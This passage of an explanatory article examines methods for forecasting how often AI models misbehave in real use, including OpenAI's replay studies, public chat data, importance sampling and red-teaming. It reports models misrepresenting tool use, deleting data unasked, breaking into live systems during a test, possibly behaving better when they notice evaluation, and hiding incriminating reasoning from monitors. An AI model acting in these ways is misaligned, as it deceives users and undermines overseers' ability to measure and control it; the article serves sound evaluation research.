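The method's best result is in the first row. False statements about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the replays predicted the new rate to within 5 per cent. In the last four rows, the forecast was further from GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was.

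OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. On a logarithmic scale, the 60 forecasts for the three releases correlated with the outcomes at 0.91. These figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and any method that distinguishes the common ones from the rare ones will do well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as predictions, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

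### Replay against hard prompts

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know which behaviours will become more common. Hard prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, so across the three releases there are 27 cases in which to predict a rise or a fall. Williams and colleagues focus mainly on the 13 cases in which the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold.

| Cases | Number | Replay right | Hard prompts right |
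|---|---|---|---|
| Changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Changed at least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| All, without extremism | 24 | 17 | 16 |

Extremism makes a large difference to the comparison because none of the four models failed any hard prompt about it. The hard-prompt test therefore predicted no change all three times, and the study counted each tie as a miss. This is a weakness of the test, because it can't forecast a change when every model passes. But across all cases of the other eight behaviours, replay's lead shrinks to one.

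The cases aren't independent either. For the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the replays predicted that all nine behaviours would become rarer, and the hard prompts predicted the same for all but extremism. Six of the nine did, so guessing that GPT-5.2 was safer all round would have scored as well as the replays.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92 per cent of the time. This figure is 12 out of the 13 cases in which the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, a condition the summary leaves out. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct 74 per cent of the time.

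The forecasts of actual rates were also closer than those from the hard prompts for six of the nine behaviours. The registered test gave a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the history of the forecasts weakens this result. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but, according to the paper, nobody on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in the rival forecasts.

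| Forecasts | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One error had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured replay, so the team was right to correct them. But the team acknowledges in the paper that a test can't confirm a hypothesis if its inputs change after the outcomes are known. The only forecasts made before release were not significantly better than those of either rival. OpenAI publicly announced that the GPT-5.4 predictions were pre-registered, without mentioning the revision.

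Sexual content, extremism and help with non-violent wrongdoing account for almost all of replay's final advantage over the hard prompts. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted only 0.7 cases per 100,000. The replays predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

### Replay against no change

GPT-5.2's old rates were a tougher rival. The study compared the methods by a loss, which is smaller for better forecasts. If a behaviour's real rate is r and the forecast is p:

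loss = −[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

Under this rule, forecasting half the true rate adds about 100 times as much to the loss for a behaviour with 300 cases per 100,000 as for one with three, so the result depends mainly on the common behaviours. Replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher because its misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on tool results. To get the p-value, the team went through every combination of swapping or not swapping the two methods' losses for each behaviour. About 66 per cent of the combinations favoured replay at least as much as the real data did, so there is no sign that replay was better overall.

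Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better on large changes, which matter most to a developer. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold and for three of the nine that changed less. But this split sorts the behaviours by how wrong GPT-5.2's rates were, so those rates are almost guaranteed to look bad in the first group and good in the second. The split is also no help before release, when the developer doesn't yet know which behaviours will change.

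A developer can combine the replays with the old model's real rate by replaying the old model as well. In the replays, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced harassment at nearly the same rate, 37.6 and 36.5 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's rate in real use was 56.0. Multiplying that by the ratio of the two replay rates gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For the nine kinds of content that the hard prompts cover, the same adjustment would have cut the median error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold. This calculation uses data from after the release, so it needs testing on a new model.

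OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts changes by comparing replays of GPT-5.6 Sol with replays of GPT-5.5, so that faults in the replay affect both models' results. It predicts about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with a rise in sexual content from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of answers and a fall in poor responses about mental health from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay system too much.

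### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool to do a calculation while acting as though it had searched the web. Replays of GPT-5.4 showed this 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A forecast can go wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use or because users have begun to bring different requests. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The total error is then a product of two ratios, with GPT-5.4 writing the answers throughout:

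forecast / real rate = (replay on old contexts / replay on new contexts) × (replay on new contexts / real rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed requests, and the second measures the effect of unfaithful replay. The two effects can cancel out. For example, if old contexts double the rate and the replay system halves it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from unfaithful replay. The team suspects the main cause was that replayed answers went through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and has since fixed this. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for any method based on sampling, because it means that contexts sampled over months of one model's use still represented the next model's contexts fairly well. However,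 the models were closely related and used in the same product. A much more capable model might attract different requests, and the paper warns against assuming that the result would hold.

Replays have probably become more faithful since. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median difference from its real rates was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for dishonest behaviour. Some of the differences for dishonest behaviour were still too large to be chance. The replays of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but replay had previously underestimated this habit 21-fold, so this is weak evidence that it doesn't occur in real use.

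The audit for new misbehaviour did better on calculator hacking. If it had been run on the replays of GPT-5.1, it would have found this behaviour before the model's release, although nobody was looking for it at the time. Calculator hacking was the only significant new fault that the team knew of in these ChatGPT deployments, so the audit has one retrospective success, on a fairly common behaviour.

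### Replay and live sampling

Like ESM, replay samples ordinary moments at random, but it has a different model respond and stops after one answer. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study's closest equivalent to ESM is its random sample of GPT-5.4's real answers after release. The study treats this sample as correct when checking its forecasts, so it can't show whether such samples are valid. The same grader also produced both the forecast and the outcome, so its mistakes affect both. If a grader wrongly flagged 100 clean answers in every 100,000, a forecast for a rare behaviour would look accurate whatever the true rates were. OpenAI says its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

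GPT-5.2's rates are a more direct test of the ESM claim, because they come from a plain random sample of one period's use and serve as the forecast for the next. On the nine behaviours that all the methods cover, these rates improved on the hard-prompt forecasts by about 95 per cent as much as replay did. So a large sample of ordinary use predicted later behaviour better than a set of chosen test items, even without replay.

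The chosen items were easy to outperform in one respect, because they weren't selected to forecast rates in real use. OpenAI builds its hard-prompt test from cases that earlier models handled badly, in order to find weaknesses, and states in its system cards that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The conversion to real-use rates was added for this study. The comparison didn't include benchmarks of ability, such as tests of mathematics or general knowledge. It also left out any benchmark designed to have the same mix of situations as real use, which would have been the hardest to outperform. All the outcomes come from one company's consumer chats, some of which the sampling frame excludes.

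### Coding agents

An agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other systems. The developer usually can't restore all of these to their original state, and giving an unreleased model access to the live ones could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used their tool simulator, whose runs another model could hardly tell from real ones. They sampled about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, uniformly from those with the complete state of the code available, and replayed the last turn of each. Giving the simulator the original run especially helps it reproduce failures such as a dropped connection, which often lead agents to misbehave. It helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one.

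When GPT-5.4 replayed its own past coding work, it misbehaved at rates that OpenAI described as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. In the replays, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Comparing a model's replays with its own past use tests whether the simulator is accurate, but a forecast also has to be accurate for a model that hasn't been used yet.

Replays of internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of the model's real use inside OpenAI then showed a rise similar in size to the predicted one. This is a promising result for forecasting from sampled use, but part of the replayed work came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the contexts were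 closer to the target than they would be in a true forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a 53 per cent fall that is too large to attribute to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Astra might therefore have behaved better partly because it noticed the simulation.

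OpenAI replies that Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags when the comparison left out every task on which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. This doesn't settle the matter, because models don't always write down what they notice. The same system card reports that Astra controls its written reasoning much better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, so a lack of signs in its reasoning is weaker evidence that it noticed nothing than it would be for earlier models. OpenAI gives more weight to a different check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol compared a real run with a simulated one and mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This shows that the simulation is good, but Astra may notice things that Sol doesn't.

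The bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations to choose which versions to try, but still bases its release decisions on live evaluation. In the simulation, tools that would change a customer's records return made-up responses. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 100 simulated conversations take under ten minutes and have exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before customers encountered them. Simulation can therefore be useful to the bank without predicting how often a behaviour will occur after release.

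### A test for outsiders

Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection, instead. They replayed the last answer in 100,000 random WildChat conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error against real ChatGPT rates was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for replays of recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

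The public data worked surprisingly well. Volunteers had the conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, in exchange for free access. Of the sampled conversations, about two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. For six behaviours tied to tools and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting finished work or promising to continue in the background, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Overall, 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not for an outsider to check a company's claim that a fault had halved.

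Outsiders also can't see a model's chain of thought. When the grader worked without it, the average error for the dishonest behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the three-model comparison, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from a confident answer alone. It roughly tripled in Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models.

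Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag answers it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that builds artificial conversations to provoke deception, sabotage and other high-stakes misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

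This agreement complicates the argument that samples of ordinary use reveal what artificial tests miss. The two methods produced nearly the same result on which model behaves better overall. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may measure a general quality that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up and complying too readily. They don't know which explanation is right.

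An OpenAI model also judged other OpenAI models in this comparison. Using the older o3 as the judge instead reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Sheahan and Carroll could check the forecasts against real use only for OpenAI's models, because the other companies' live traffic is private.

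## Rare, high-stakes use: what random samples miss and what can be added

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behaviour would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

A random sample can miss a failure for three reasons. The failure may be rare in every context, so each answer has a tiny chance of showing it. The context may be rare, such as a user describing a medical emergency, even if the model often fails in it. Or the context may be absent from the sampling frame because it involves an excluded customer, the developer's internal work or an unreleased tool.

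Drawing more outputs helps with rare behaviours and rare contexts, but slowly. It doesn't help with absent contexts at all.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer grades n random outputs and finds no case of a behaviour. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

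| Outputs graded, no cases found | Highest plausible rate | Cases this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. A developer who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing it needs to sample 30 million.

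The 3/n bound assumes independent draws and a grader that never misses a case. If the grader catches only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also rises if the outputs are clustered, for example if all million come from a few thousand users.

Discovering an unfamiliar fault takes more than one case, because someone has to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues therefore calculated how common a new type of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations to find it. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that the audit would detect any type that appeared at least ten times. They accepted a 5 per cent chance of missing at least one type, or 0.5 per cent for each of the ten.

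For a sample of about 700,000 answers, the threshold is 2.86 cases per 100,000. A type that occurs at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A type that occurs once per 100,000 answers would have a 17 per cent chance of appearing at least ten times.

The audit found no new type. If the assumptions hold, this rules out new types above the threshold, but one just below it could still produce about 28,000 cases in a billion answers. The weakest assumption is that any type that appears ten times in the audit will be recognised. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have detected calculator hacking, a relatively common fault.

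### Frequency and harm

A behaviour rate counts every failure equally. A developer who cares about harm needs to weight each failure by how much damage it does:

expected harm per output = Σ w_c p_c s_c

As before, w_c is context c's share of outputs and p_c is the probability of failure in it. The new term, s_c, is the average severity of a failure there. Here is an example with a million answers:

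| | Ordinary requests | High-stakes requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 999,900 | 100 |
| Probability of failure | 1% | 2% |
| Expected failures | 9,999 | 2 |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm | 9,999 | 20,000 |

The high-stakes requests produce 0.02 per cent of the failures but two thirds of the harm. If an update halves the failure probability for ordinary requests, the behaviour rate falls by half but the harm falls by only a sixth. If it instead halves the failure probability for high-stakes requests, the harm falls by a third and the behaviour rate barely changes.

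The severity figures are judgements. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI models rated the severity of faults from 0 to 7, and more capable models gave ratings closer to those of human experts. But a fault rated 6 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one rated 3, so a developer can't use these ratings directly as the severity figures in the formula.

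For failures where even one case would be unacceptable, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure in N uses, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the failure rate. To keep this chance below 1 per cent over a billion uses, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 100 billion. Showing this with a random sample containing no failures would take 300 billion draws, 300 times the number of uses.

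### Recording triggered by an event

ESM researchers have the same difficulty with events such as panic attacks and binge eating, because a few random signals a day will mostly miss them. To capture these events, they use event-contingent sampling, in which participants fill in a form whenever the event happens. Myin-Germeys and Kuppens describe a study of social situations in which this method recorded more interactions than random signals did, with similar data quality.

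Other researchers use burst designs, which add a rapid series of signals after a trigger. The trigger can be an event the participant logs or a measurement that crosses a threshold. According to m-Path, which provides software for experience sampling studies, both kinds of burst capture more intense emotions than a regular schedule.

Event-triggered forms show what an event is like, but they don't reliably measure how often it happens. Participants have to recognise the event, decide that it counts and make the effort to report it. *The Experience Sampling Method in Monitoring Social Interactions Among Children and Adolescents* points out that a missing report can mean either that nothing happened or that the person chose not to reply. Looking out for an event can also inflate the count. *Conversational Time Travel* cites a diary study whose participants reported more thoughts than usual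 because they had to record them.

Event-triggered forms record nothing between events, so researchers often combine them with regular prompts. *Intensive Longitudinal Methods Among Adults With Breast or Lung Cancer* reviews 41 studies, six of which added event-triggered reports to another schedule. In four of the six, patients filled in an extra form when they had an adverse event.

For a chatbot, the trigger can be a user's complaint or a less explicit sign that something has gone wrong. Sheahan had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

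In one case, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows, although the user's ambiguous request may have meant only certain cells. The mistake became apparent when the user ran the macro and reported that all the data had gone. A grader shown only a single replayed answer would probably have missed the mistake.

Reading only flagged conversations can nearly double the rate at which a reader finds violations, but still miss most of them. Suppose 10 per cent of conversations are flagged for a worsening mood, and 2 per cent of those contain a violation, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. A reader would find one violation in every 50 flagged conversations, compared with one in every 91 in a random sample, but would miss the 82 per cent of violations that are in unflagged conversations.

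This trigger works badly when someone other than the user is harmed. In another of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and the search found the conversation only because the user became anxious about getting a reply. In a third case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found it because the message expressed distress, and might have missed a calm scammer. The trigger also misses harm that users enjoy, as many did in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

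To estimate an overall rate from triggered cases, the developer also needs a random sample of the conversations that triggered nothing. The developer then weights each group's rate by its share of all conversations. If 10% of conversations set off a trigger, and the behaviour appears in 2% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.1%.

### Stratified sampling

A developer can use stratified sampling, dividing contexts into groups, or strata, and sampling some more heavily than others. This works well for measuring failures in rare contexts, provided the developer can recognise those contexts.

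Suppose 0.01 per cent of a chatbot's conversations are about medical emergencies, and the model gives dangerous advice in 2 per cent of them. A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations contains about ten emergencies and has an 82 per cent chance of including no dangerous advice about emergencies. If the developer instead samples 10,000 conversations only from those about emergencies, it will see about 200 failures and can estimate the 2 per cent rate with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. A uniform sample would need 100 million conversations to include as many emergencies.

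The developer then has to undo the distortion it has introduced. Suppose it also draws 100,000 other conversations, in which the model gives dangerous advice 0.1 per cent of the time. The two samples together contain about 300 failures in 110,000 conversations, or 0.27 per cent. This is far too high, because emergencies make up a tenth of the draws but only a ten-thousandth of the traffic. Weighting each stratum by its true share gives the correct overall rate:

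0.9999 × 0.1% + 0.0001 × 2% = 0.1002%

In this calculation, each emergency counts about a thousandth as much as each ordinary conversation, because it was about a thousand times as likely to be sampled.

Severity can also guide how many draws each stratum receives. If every draw takes the same effort, the developer gets the most precise estimate of total harm by dividing the draws in proportion to w × s × √(p(1 − p)), where w, s and p are the stratum's share of traffic, severity and failure probability. For the ordinary and high-stakes requests in the harm example, this rule gives 58 per cent of the draws to the high-stakes requests, which make up 0.01 per cent of the total. The developer has to guess s and p first, then adjust the numbers of draws as results come in.

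A person or a classifier must find the emergencies before anyone can sample them. If a classifier catches every emergency but also flags 0.1 per cent of other conversations, only 9 per cent of the flagged conversations will be emergencies. A random sample of 10,000 flagged conversations would still include about 900 emergencies and 18 cases of dangerous advice, compared with ten emergencies in a uniform sample of 100,000 conversations.

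Emergencies that the classifier misses are a bigger problem because they stay in the ordinary stratum, where the developer will almost never draw them. They may also be the ones people describe in unusual ways, and the model may handle those worst.

### Importance sampling

Stratification can't help if a behaviour is equally rare in every context, since no group of contexts is worth sampling more heavily. Importance sampling is a more general method that can. The tester draws from an altered distribution q, in which the behaviour is common, then weights each draw by how likely it was under the original distribution p:

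estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here x is one draw, and h(x) is 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and an altered copy does so 30 per cent of the time. In the simplest case, each harmful answer is 3,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. Then 500 answers from the copy will include about 150 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/3,000, and the estimate of the original model's rate is 150 / (3,000 × 500), or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model has a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones.

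The method's estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce everything that p can. But if q hardly ever produces one kind of harmful answer, a typical sample will contain none of that kind, and the estimate will be too low without any sign that something is wrong.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in a very simple setting. They gave random strings of tokens (words and word fragments) to language models with only one, two or four layers, and tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular next token. They found the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. The methods they tested could run the model only 65,536 times.

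The importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make the model output the chosen token. Activation extrapolation, another approach, doesn't need such inputs. Its better version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each recording into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, assuming that the parts vary independently. This turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary random sampling.

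Importance sampling fails when the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that applies a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that nobody can reverse. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that these searches often give estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Before scoring such estimates, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that can handle zeros without this adjustment.

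Another newly proposed method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be reached in six steps, with a tenth of the cases passing each step. At every step, the method keeps the cases that came closest to the event, makes varied copies of them and uses those to estimate the proportion that will pass the next step. Multiplying the proportions gives the final probability. The method works on the AI model's internal activity, so it also depends on how well a fitted model describes that activity.

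When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Safety auditors might prefer to overestimate, since they would waste some effort but be less likely to miss a real danger.

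These methods are still far from being able to measure a chatbot's behaviour. The behaviours they measure are a single token long, and the inputs are random strings that hardly resemble sentences. Importance sampling over inputs also requires knowing the probability of each input in normal use. Testers can calculate this for a random string whose distribution they chose, but nobody knows the probability that a real user will type a particular message.

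### Rare answers to a fixed request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by fixing the request and sampling only the answers, whose probabilities come from the model itself. They first gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

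| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from errors by the model that graded the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request sampled 10,000 times without producing a harmful answer would still have a 63 per cent chance of being counted as harmful. But the figures still show that a single safe answer is weak evidence about the next 10,000.

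To avoid generating so many answers, the team created unsafe versions of each model by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. The pattern comes from the average difference between the model's activity on safe and unsafe examples. The steered model's predictions can also be blended with the original's, or the steered model can write the first few tokens and the original can finish. Both methods keep the answers closer to what the original might write, so the weights vary less.

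The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in two models, using 20 leading questions for each fault. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was greatest for the rarest faults.

The team then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Small changes in wording often changed the risk greatly. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but 19 per cent for the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another user words the request differently.

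Angell and colleagues list several limits of their method. It needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models, and it depends on a grader that can make mistakes. They tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering, and on prompts likely to cause trouble. The smallest estimates are also hard to check, because one is 5 in a trillion and the comparison sample had only 10,000 answers per request.

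### Extrapolating to a larger deployment

Another approach measures risk on a small set of prompts and predicts the highest risk from any prompt in a much larger set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Let Q(n) be the failure probability exceeded by only one prompt in n. For many distributions, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

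Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that one prompt in 100 fails at least 0.01 per cent of the time and one in 1,000 fails at least 0.1 per cent of the time. Between these two points, −ln Q falls by a quarter. Reducing it by another quarter at each step gives the forecasts in the last two rows:

| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
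| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |

In a deployment with 100,000 prompts, the developer should therefore expect the model to fail on the riskiest prompt about 2 per cent of the time, even though no test prompt was nearly that risky. The real method fits the trend to the ten riskiest test prompts.

Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude models. Another Claude model wrote the prompts, which asked for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest failure probability of any prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all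 the prompts.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 75 per cent of cases the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers change their prompts in response to the model or customers find new uses for it. The test also has to be large enough to include the dangerous part of the distribution. If the worst failures occur in a kind of conversation that makes up 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none of that kind. The ten riskiest prompts in the test will then all be of other kinds, and the trend among them may not help predict failures in the missing kind.

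Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates. They used 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70 per cent. But rewordings of the same request could fall into both groups, which makes this test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

### Whether altered models fail in the same way

Importance sampling needs an altered model whose failures resemble the original's. *PosteriorBench* tests how well existing methods achieve this. The research group Transluce and collaborators had a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, write 50 million answers to each of 20 WildChat prompts. They labelled the billion answers for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, so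 even the rarest appeared in about 500 answers.

Each method must build a sampler that shows the behaviour at least 10 per cent of the time. The benchmark compares the sampler's cases with the original model's using two versions of KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero when they are identical. Forward KL is high if the sampler leaves out kinds of cases that the original model produces, and reverse KL is high if the sampler produces cases that the original would almost never write.

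No method was both efficient and faithful. Writing system prompts that encourage the behaviour took little compute, but the results barely improved after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training the model further on genuine cases kept improving the results, but it took about a million runs to catch up with the methods that used less compute. It needs so many runs because finding one genuine case of a one-in-100,000 behaviour takes 100,000 answers on average. More elaborate training methods from earlier research were no more efficient.

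Steering, the technique that Angell and colleagues used, failed badly on some behaviours. In one task, the prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means and the behaviour being measured was swearing. The genuine cases read like ordinary explanations with a swear word in them, but the steered model wrote mostly gibberish with swear words. The original model would almost never write such an answer, so the answer's weight is close to zero and it gives almost no information about the true rate.

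This doesn't overturn the results of Angell and colleagues, who checked their estimates against brute force. But in *PosteriorBench*, steering's failures depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity, so success with harmful requests is weak evidence that it will work for another fault. The benchmark also supports Angell and colleagues' choice to let the sampler and the original model share the writing. Every method combined with the original model in this way became more faithful, and more faithful samplers gave more accurate estimates of the rate.

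The main tests use a very small model and answers of at most 50 tokens, so results could differ for larger models or longer answers. The low-compute methods were also unfaithful on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two behaviours that need a grader's judgement, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, although neither was especially rare (about 22 and 86 cases per 100,000 answers). These methods therefore cannot yet estimate the rate of a subtle one-in-ten-million failure.

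### Red-teaming and constructed scenarios

A red team searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. In an afternoon, it can find a failure that a million random draws would miss, and a single example proves that the failure is possible. The developer can then fix it before release.

Red-teaming doesn't show how often a failure will happen in real use, because the team chooses inputs likely to cause it. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed, that rate reflects the team's skill and persistence as well as the model's weaknesses. Users might write something similar once in a thousand conversations or once in a billion. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can calculate the weights. Testers usually can't calculate them for messages from real people.

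A search can also miss failures. Jones and colleagues note that it may cover the wrong kind of input or stop before reaching the worst one. For example, no model failed OpenAI's hard prompts about extremism, but graders flagged extremist content in the same models' real use at rates from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers. The highest rate would mean 46,000 flagged answers in a billion.

Testers study contexts that no log contains mainly by constructing scenarios, inventing the situation and often the tools as well. Williams and colleagues warn that even stratified or importance sampling would not be enough if a model's new abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out. *PosteriorBench* cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. A random sample of ChatGPT conversations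 could not have included this incident, because it happened outside ChatGPT. OpenAI considers traditional tests better than its replays for rare, severe failures, and recommends using both.

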